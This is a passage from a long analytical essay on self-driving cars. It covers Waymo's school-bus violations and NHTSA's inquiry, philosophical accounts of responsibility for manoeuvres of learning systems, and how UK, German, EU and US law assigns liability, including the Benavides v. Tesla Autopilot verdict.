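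Engineers have to test any repair for new faults. In the August release, for example, a change to prediction caused trouble in a feature that nobody had touched. One useful test of the school-bus fix would be to have a fire engine come up behind a car that is waiting for a bus. If the new priority is too rigid, the car will block the fire engine.

Small trials reveal little about rare faults. If a car fails in one encounter out of 1,000, 50 trial encounters will pass without a failure about 95% of the time. In early December 2025 the Austin school district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite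 software update, new video shows*, so the company may not have meant it to prove the fix worked.

Citations work better on human drivers than on Waymo. FOX 7 Austin reports that about 98% of people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. But a driver can respond to a fine by being more careful, whereas Waymo's engineers have to find out what to change.

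### The inquiry into the fix

NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA, which has not found that the fix failed, will assess whether it was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents.

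The fix may have corrected the fault it addressed while cars kept passing buses for other reasons. Waymo links only 12 citations to that fault, the last on 14 November 2025. Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so at least eight had no acknowledged link to it. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that starts three months before the August release (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Austin's transport director also said some cars had not stopped at all, which does not fit well with a fault that made waiting cars set off too early.

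Some violations may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. The Austin district complained of five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November, but installation of the fix continued until 17 November. Investigators need to know which software version each car was running to tell whether it had the fix. The violations in December and January came after every affected car had it.

Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was much longer, so the cars did not necessarily get worse. For example, if there were 10 violations in the two months before a fix and 15 in the year after it, 60% would come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.25. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, so secrecy again prevents anyone outside the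 agency and Waymo from calculating the real rates.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, because the period includes the start of a new school year and Austin had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses. But a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in Waymo's first known case. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car has encountered a stopped school bus. If the agency published violations and encounters for each software release, outsiders could check whether the violation rate had fallen.

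## Moral responsibility for a manoeuvre nobody chose

Finding out why an automated car made a manoeuvre does not settle who is morally responsible for it. Suppose a driverless car swings out to pass a double-parked van and injures an oncoming cyclist. No engineer wrote a rule for this manoeuvre, and nobody in the car or at a remote desk approved it. Investigators might trace it to a gap in the training data and still disagree about whether anyone did wrong.

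### Four meanings of responsibility

| Question | What the answer depends on | Possible answer for the injured cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | Whose conduct made a difference | The company whose software drove, and the courier who double-parked |
| Who is blameworthy? | Who acted wrongly or carelessly, without a good excuse | A manager who ignored tests in which the car pulled out too early |
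| Who owes an explanation? | Who played a part and has the relevant information | The company, even if it did nothing wrong |
| Who owes compensation? | A rule or promise about who bears the loss | The company or an insurer, possibly without any fault |

One party can be responsible for causing a crash and another for explaining what a car did during it. In the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, a human driver caused the first impact, but Cruise owed regulators a full account of what its own car did next. Cruise was wrong not to give one, whether or not anybody there could have predicted the car's behaviour.

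An expert group advising the European Commission made separate recommendations on explanation, blame and compensation in 2020. Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, writes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that the group wanted to avoid two opposite dangers: impunity, where nobody is open to blame for an avoidable crash, and scapegoating, where blame falls on someone who had no real chance of performing their assigned role. Santoni de Sio adds that opaque software is only one obstacle to a good explanation, since companies and laws can also leave nobody willing or obliged to answer questions.

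### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could justly take the blame. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine has a specification. The operator answers for what the machine does within it, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from it.
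3. A neural network's behaviour depends on weights that its makers cannot interpret, so they cannot predict its particular actions.
4. Useful learning machines have to keep learning while they work, which makes some errors unavoidable.
5. Operators often cannot supervise these machines, which may have more information than they do or react too fast.
6. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither its makers nor its operators have enough knowledge and control to be responsible.

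One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the learning method was sound and that nobody could have predicted this particular wait.

Most current driving policies have weights that stay fixed between releases, so the claim that machines must keep learning while they work does not fit them. A company can therefore test the same policy that will later drive on the road. It still cannot read the policy's reasons from the weights, so a weaker form of the claim about unpredictable actions still holds. Matthias also discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. A company can owe compensation for something it could not predict.

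Much then depends on whether statistical knowledge is enough for blame. Matthias thinks it isn't, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving policy misjudges one pass in 100,000 and its fleet passes 50,000 parked vans a day. The company knows to expect about one misjudged pass every two days, though it cannot predict which pass it will be.

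### Replies to the argument

A company in that position chose to put the policy on the road knowing that it would sometimes fail. On this reply, responsibility does not require knowledge of the particular action. Someone who fires a gun through a hedge and hits a walker is to blame even if they did not know anyone was there. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Wood and Rebera likewise write that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will be dangerous. In 2023 the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp concluded that there is no responsibility gap. On their view, either nobody is to blame for the harm or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame.

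This seems the most convincing reply, though it shifts the dispute to whether the risk was acceptable. If the company tested its policy thoroughly and its cars injure far fewer cyclists than human drivers do, perhaps nobody is to blame for this collision. Harm without blame would not be a new problem. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. He thinks the technician is blameless and that society should bear the cost. The cyclist's case could be similar, as long as somebody explains what happened and pays for the injury.

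Another reply is that several people can share responsibility for a manoeuvre even if none of them fully controlled it. One engineer may have selected too few recordings of drivers waiting behind vans, a manager may have set the penalty for collisions too low, and a tester may have approved the release despite several near misses. Each can answer for their own part. This reply is weaker if every contribution was reasonable by itself, or if everyone can blame somebody else. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, warns that deep learning could become "codified irresponsibility", a convenient way for companies to avoid both liability and learning. Holding the company responsible as a whole reduces this danger, since its combined records may reveal a risk that no single employee knew about.

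A person or company can also accept responsibility in advance, much as a guarantor takes on somebody else's debt. On this view, responsibility does not always depend on control. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could agree beforehand to accept blame and punishment for harm done by autonomous weapons. Maximilian Kiener rejected that proposal in 2022, but argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes. Kiener's narrower claim is more plausible, because a promise can create a duty to explain or to pay but cannot make someone who acted carefully guilty of carelessness.

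Accepting responsibility is also fairer when the party accepting it has real power over the system. A carmaker that promises to answer for its software can test, change or withdraw it, while a driver who agrees to supervise it can do none of these.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a machine failure that they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the operator's expense.

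Elish thinks this goes beyond ordinary scapegoating, because the way a system divides control can direct blame towards the operator before anything goes wrong. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the only malfunction under those standards is the pilot's. Driver assistance has a similar structure when its approval depends on a person correcting its mistakes.

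Elish expects the misplaced blame of a moral crumple zone mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which the operator could apparently have done something. No moral crumple zone formed in the 1980s when a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known about the error, and inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Within days of the 2018 Tempe crash, however, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. The NTSB published its first account of the software failures two months after the crash.

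The Tempe operator is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, because she was watching her phone and deserved some blame. But the idea still fits, because only she faced prosecution although Uber had designed her job.

The case is clearer when a supervising driver is watching the road and the car suddenly swerves. Santoni de Sio cites a simulator study in which a system failed suddenly near a bend and participants had two seconds to react. None regained control. Blaming a driver in that position would be unjust, even one who had agreed to supervise the car. Assigning responsibility requires asking what the driver could have noticed, how much time the driver had to react, and who decided to allow so little time.

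The remote worker who misjudged the school bus in Austin had more opportunity to judge correctly, because the car was stationary. If the bus's signals were plain in the images, the answer was careless. But Waymo designed the question and the car's response to it, so the worker may not have known that a one-word answer would let the car proceed. Misplaced blame is a particular risk here because reporters can quote a typed "No" more easily than they can explain a flaw in the software's design.

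Other road users can absorb blame too. Google reported that human drivers were at fault in almost all the accidents involving its early self-driving cars, many of which were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have helped cause some of these collisions by driving more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected.

### How people assign blame

Awad et al. (2020) tested whether people blame the human more than the machine. Participants read short accounts of a car killing a pedestrian. In most versions, a main driver controlled the car and a second driver could override the first, and either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants then rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on scales up to 100.

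If the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. But when the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants in the first two studies (786 and 382 people) blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine.

This difference arose partly because people blamed the machine less when a human was present. In the second study, the average rating for the machine or its maker was 75.6 when the machine drove alone. It fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to supervise, and to 48.5 when the human was the main driver with the machine as backup. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may react too weakly to faulty software in cars with shared control, so safety standards for these cars may have to come from legislation instead of court cases.

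The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The gap between human and machine was only 3.6 points in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. It was 10.7 points in a fourth study and 2.6 in a fifth, the largest, with 2,000 participants. The main analyses also combine ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility, although a person can cause harm without being blameworthy.

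*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021) reports what looks like the opposite result. In its first study, 198 participants each read six stories in which a human or a machine made a mistake that led to a crash. They blamed the machines more, and they blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in simple situations than in complex ones. The two sets of results may be compatible, because these stories had only one driver. People could hold a machine to a higher standard when it drives alone but shift the blame to a human driver when there is one. Testing this would require an experiment that used the same mistakes with and without a supervising driver.

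*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) supports the idea of a crumple zone more directly. Participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. The researchers also analysed 238 written comments and found that participants who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings, including the car's design, held the manufacturer more responsible and the driver less so. This suggests that blame may depend on which facts come to mind, although participants may have written their comments to justify ratings they had already given.

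All of these experiments used invented crashes and brief descriptions. A jury hears far more evidence, and its members have to agree on a verdict. The results are probably a better guide to how people react to the first news reports of a crash than to how juries decide. They also cannot show how people *ought* to assign blame.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is an attempt to prevent both the responsibility gap and the crumple zone through design. The idea came from debates about autonomous weapons, and in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people it serves or affects. The second, tracing, requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and can properly answer for it.

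In the earlier example, a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. Tracking requires the car's behaviour to change when the reasons change. For instance, if it would pass on a clear, straight road, it should stay behind when a bend hides oncoming traffic. Tracing requires somebody at the company to know that the policy sometimes crosses solid lines and to be able to justify it. A policy that responded well to reasons but that nobody at the company understood would satisfy tracking but not tracing. Tracing could also be satisfied without tracking, if a well-informed manager answers for a car that ignores the cyclist's safety.

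This account answers Matthias by changing what counts as control. A person need not steer the car or predict each manoeuvre, so long as the car reliably responds to the right reasons. Sitting behind the wheel does not by itself give a person control. Santoni de Sio argues that the people behind the wheel in the Uber crash and in fatal Tesla crashes lacked meaningful control. The cars responded more to the goals of the manufacturers and regulators who had put them on the road without ensuring that people could use them safely.

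The account does not settle whose reasons should take priority when they conflict. A legislator could decide in advance that automated cars may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist, the car could hand the decision to a person, or the car could decide and others could judge its decision afterwards. Santoni de Sio thinks each option can preserve meaningful control, but by different people. A person asked to decide needs enough time and information to do so responsibly.

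### Scoring paths against human reasons

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to measure tracking. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic. They compared four paths, one that stayed behind the cyclist and three that overtook with a small, medium or large gap.

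Each path received a score from the viewpoint of a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants safety and comfort. With one reason per person, the formula is:

S(T) = B(w) × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)]

*T* is a path, each *F* is one person's average score for that path, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight given to that person. The driver's score, for example, stays at 1 until the car has followed the cyclist for too long, then falls, reaching e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after five seconds. *B* is 1 if all three people have equal weight and 0 if anyone has none.

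With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the largest gap, and giving more to the policymaker favoured staying behind. In some cases, a small change in the weights changed the preferred path.

The path that passed closest to the cyclist came first, which is a reason for caution. The result depends heavily on the researchers' scoring rules, and the lane-keeping rule penalises crossing the line only mildly. Under the published formula, a car two metres over the line still scores about 0.67 at that moment, whereas a police officer might regard any crossing as simply a violation. The balance term *B* also protects the cyclist less than it seems to. It depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies all four scores equally and cannot change which path comes first.

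Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine the right weights and was tested on only one simple scene. The method's main advantage is that regulators could use it to compare planned paths without seeing a company's source code. However, a high score shows only that a path agrees with certain reasons. The policy might have produced the same path because of something irrelevant, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket.

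### Testing whether reasons change the decision

A better test of tracking is to change the reasons and see whether the decision changes. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) did this with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model. The team gave each version a still image of the cyclist scene with a written description, and asked whether an automated car should overtake or stay behind. Some prompts also listed the 13 kinds of reason from the team's earlier interviews with specialists, and told the model to put avoiding physical harm first.

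Without the list, every version recommended staying behind in all 30 runs of each prompt. With the list, the full GPT-4.1 recommended overtaking in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step or compare the two options. The smallest version never recommended overtaking with the list alone, and did so in at most 11 of 30 runs with the extra instructions.

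The researchers then put an oncoming car in the scene and varied the circumstances over 3,600 runs of the full model. A statistical model of the results gives these chances of overtaking when one thing changes and the rest stay as in the starting case:

| Change | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
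| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds spent behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming car is encouraging, since more time makes overtaking safer. The time spent behind the cyclist made no statistically significant difference, although it should matter to both the cyclist and the passenger. A hurried passenger made overtaking less likely, which the researchers had not expected.

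The effect of explanation length is the most troubling result, because the number of sentences the model may write has no bearing on whether it should overtake a cyclist. A shorter limit also had opposite effects in different traffic. In an earlier set of runs on an empty road, it raised the rate of overtaking from 77% to 97% with the prompt that compared options, but with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, it cut the rate from 93% to zero. With no limit on length, the model therefore overtook more often when a car was coming than when the road was empty.

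Suryana and colleagues counted the 93% as agreement with experts, but the experts had considered a scene in which the opposite lane was empty. The researchers also chose the prompt partly because it produced the overtaking they wanted, so the test probably overstates how well the model responds to reasons in general. They caution that their results do not establish a causal link between reasons and decisions. That is too modest in one respect, because they controlled the prompt, and adding the list of reasons clearly changed the answers. It is still unknown whether the content of the reasons made the difference or whether the list merely signalled that breaking the rule was acceptable.

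None of the three versions was a driving policy, and answers without a length limit took 16 to 20 seconds, far too long for traffic. The same test could work on a real policy if engineers changed the scene instead of the prompt, for instance by moving the oncoming car closer. Even a policy that passed would satisfy only the tracking condition, so the company would still need someone who knows when the policy crosses solid lines and can answer for it when a crossing injures somebody.

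## How the law assigns liability

Somebody has to pay for an injured cyclist's treatment, whether or not anybody deserves blame. To win compensation, she must usually prove that the defendant was at fault or supplied a defective product, and that this caused her injury. She may have a video and a police report, while the company has the model, the logs and the engineers who understand them.

This imbalance can end a case before trial. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a New York woman sued Tesla, alleging that a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of her car. The court considered an expert witness essential in cases about complex software and vehicle controls. She had none, so the judge dismissed her claim without deciding whether the touchscreen was faulty.

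Courts can still deal with software that outsiders cannot fully examine. The Next Web's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) describes an Australian regulator's case against Trivago over how the hotel-booking site ranked its offers. The court set rules to protect trade secrets, and both sides called experts. Even without full access, the regulator's expert showed that the rankings did not match Trivago's promise of the best price. But the regulator was a public agency studying a system that ranked offers repeatedly, whereas the cyclist has only one crash to study and must fund her case herself.

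### One crash under three kinds of rule

Suppose the log shows that the car detected the oncoming cyclist, but nobody can establish why its end-to-end policy still produced a path round the van.

In a negligence claim, the cyclist must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented the crash. The company need not have foreseen this particular manoeuvre. The Next Web compares such claims to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 British case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. A drinks manufacturer cannot predict what snails will do, but it can be negligent if its bottling process lets them in. Similarly, a company may be negligent if it tested or monitored its policy badly.

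The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 for how much care is enough. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the chance of harm and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting for a longer gap in traffic costs 10 cents per pass in delay. It prevents one crash in every five million passes, and a crash does $1 million of harm. The precaution then saves an expected 20 cents per pass, so the company should have taken it. This calculation needs test results and fleet statistics, but not an explanation of the policy's weights.

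Causation is harder to prove. The cyclist must show that the precaution would have kept *this* car behind the van. That might require replaying the log with the stricter rule added, which she can't do without the company's software.

A product liability claim concerns the car itself, so the company can lose even if it was careful. Many US states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which requires much of the same calculation. Another test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test seems to favor the cyclist, since people expect a car not to drive into someone it has detected. However, some courts doubt that consumers have clear expectations about complex technology.

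Strict liability for operating a vehicle goes further, because the cyclist does not have to prove a defect. She has to show only that the car's operation injured her, and how badly. The owner or insurer pays, which closes the financial part of the responsibility gap without deciding who was to blame.

An economic argument also supports strict liability. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser distinguish between controlling a driver's behaviour and controlling the outcome. They favour controlling the outcome because behaviour such as merging is hard to specify in advance, but its results are easy to measure. By the same reasoning, a company that pays for every injury can work out for itself which of better training, better sensors or slower driving would prevent the most harm for the money.

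The main objection to strict liability is that it can penalise a safer driver. Suppose human drivers injure ten cyclists over a certain distance and are at fault for six, while driverless cars injure seven over the same distance. If human drivers pay only when they are at fault and companies always pay, the companies pay for seven injuries and the human drivers for six, even though the driverless cars injured fewer cyclists. Germany avoids most of this distortion by applying strict liability to ordinary cars too.

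### Britain separates prosecution from compensation

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for how a vehicle drives from the person in the car to an authorised self-driving entity, which every authorised vehicle must have. The International Transport Forum notes that this entity could be the carmaker, a software designer or a joint venture between them.

A person who could take control but is not driving is the "user-in-charge", roughly equivalent to a fallback user. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity ends if the car prompts the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The person remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

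Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who relies on this immunity in a criminal case has to prove certain facts. The best evidence that the car was driving itself will often be in the car's records, so the user-in-charge's defence may depend on the company.

The Act makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold information they must provide. A more serious offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured. A company that left out the dragging of a pedestrian, as Cruise did in its first reports, could face prosecution under such a rule. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

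Compensation comes mainly from an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's summary, explains that a single insurer covers the driver and any victim of an accident that a self-driving vehicle causes. The cyclist would have to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that it was defective. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This rule doesn't cover driver assistance, because a person is still driving.

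Much of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* needs later regulations to bring it into force. Only Part 7, on general matters, took effect on the day the Act passed. The first commencement regulations followed in December 2025, according to TSO's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2025* (2025). Most of Part 5, on permits for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Nobody can use the new immunity until ministers bring Part 2 into force and authorise a vehicle.

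### Germany makes the keeper pay

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, so the job resembles remote assistance more than driving.

The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or the company that runs it, is liable for death, injury or damage arising from its operation. This rule long predates automation and also applies to ordinary cars. The keeper can avoid liability only in narrow cases, such as force majeure (an extraordinary outside event), and a software error would not qualify. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor.

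Under German law, if a supervisor approved the pass that injured the cyclist, the cyclist would not have to prove that the approval was careless or find out whether the policy or the supervisor made the mistake. Her own carelessness could reduce the award. The law caps this liability at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries involving automated driving, twice the usual limit. To recover more, she would need another claim, such as negligence.

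The keeper must also store data about the vehicle's operation, including interventions by the technical supervisor. An injured person can request the data needed for a claim. The data is most useful in a further claim against the manufacturer, where the reason for the manoeuvre may matter again.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

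The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive helps in several ways. In the cyclist's case, they would work roughly as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence, such as a video, to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
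3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective.
4. If the company discloses everything but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, she has to show only that a defect or causal link is *likely*. The court then presumes it.
5. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the cyclist swerved into the car's path too late for it to stop.

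The Directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of UN Regulation No. 185 might lead to this presumption once the regulation is binding.

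Much depends on how national courts interpret "excessively difficult" and "likely". A strict judge might require an expensive expert report to show that a defect is likely, which would bring back part of the old problem. Companies may also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries can choose to remove this defence. The defence should be hard to prove if ordinary testing would have exposed the dangerous passes, even though nobody could have explained them.

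Countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved its implementing bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, the cyclist generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

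The 1985 rules will continue to apply to cars already on the market, so two identical cars could be subject to different rules. The preamble treats a car substantially changed by a software update as newly placed on the market. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a newly trained driving policy counts as such a change.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people with fault-based claims, through disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A negligence claim against a fleet operator, for example over bad remote advice, therefore still depends on national rules.

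### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on driving automation concerns a driver-assistance system, so a person was legally the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode the system's 45 mph limit for that road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

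According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, McGee's car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times. After one of these "strikeouts", he often pulled over, put the car in park and then resumed using Autopilot.

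The claimants' expert, Mary Cummings, could not establish why the car had failed to brake. Autopilot might have suppressed the emergency braking system, or that system might have failed on its own. The claimants called the relationship between the two "opaque". Their case might have ended there if the law had required them to explain the failure.

Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to a jury because the experts had identified other defects, namely that Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that its monitoring did too little to keep them attentive. Under Florida law, a defect must be a substantial cause of the injury but need not be the only or main one. McGee had admitted that driving safely was his job, but he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

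In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019 and that McGee alone had caused it. This is a reasonable answer to the claim about braking, but a weaker one to the claim about where Autopilot could be used. According to the claimants, Cadillac's Super Cruise was already restricted to suitable roads, and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017.

#### The missing data

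Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the claimants for years that it did not have this data. Thadani and Siddiqui recount in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how the claimants recovered the car's computer from the police in 2024 and hired a hacker. He found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

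Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing, and that the data helped its case by showing that McGee had time to react. Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay for retrieving it. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not retrieve such data after a crash today.

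The recovered data shows that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would have cut the impact speed from 62 mph to about 15 mph. If the car had only warned McGee, and he had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked just as hard, he would still have hit the Tahoe at about 56 mph. Keeping him attentive earlier in the drive would probably have helped more than a last-second alarm.

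#### The award and the appeal

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and driver attention.

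The jury put the claimants' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share at 33%, or $42.57 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides Tesla's share into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately.

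Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety technology without adding all the others, so carmakers may respond by offering fewer of them. This is a real risk, but carmakers could also limit a feature to the roads it was designed for.

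The objections to the punitive damages are stronger. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, and the Chamber argues that the cap should be based on Tesla's share of that award, not the full $129 million. That would reduce the punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to about $170 million. The Chamber also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

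The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla's appeal (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make systems like Autopilot died in committee in March 2026. The claimants answer that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

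The claimants won without explaining why the car had not braked, largely because they could point to the way Tesla had designed the driver's role. A cyclist hit by a driverless car could not use that argument and would have to show that something was wrong with the driving itself.

### Treating the computer as a driver

In 2023 the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen proposed a simpler claim for such cases. A statute would give the "computer driver" the same duty of care that a human driver owes other road users. If the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer would pay.

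The main question in the cyclist's case would be whether a reasonable human driver would have pulled out. A court could answer it with the evidence used in ordinary crash cases, such as video, speeds and lines of sight. The cyclist would not have to find a faulty weight or propose a better design, so even a claim for a broken wrist might be worth bringing. When a car asks a person to take over, Koopman and Widen would generally protect that person from blame for at least ten seconds after the request.

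One objection is that a human standard can be too lenient. If a child runs out and a human driver could not have stopped in time, the company would escape this claim even if a car with working lidar should have stopped. Koopman and Widen would leave product liability available for such cases, but the child's family would then have to prove a defect.

Others object that the standard is too harsh on a fleet that is safer than people overall. In 2017 the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed that a manufacturer should meet its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing shows its vehicles are at least twice as safe as human-driven ones. This would give companies a clear target, but the cyclist would have no design claim after a mistake that any careful person would have avoided. A human driver with 30 years of safe driving still has to pay after running a red light, and it is hard to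 see why a company should not.

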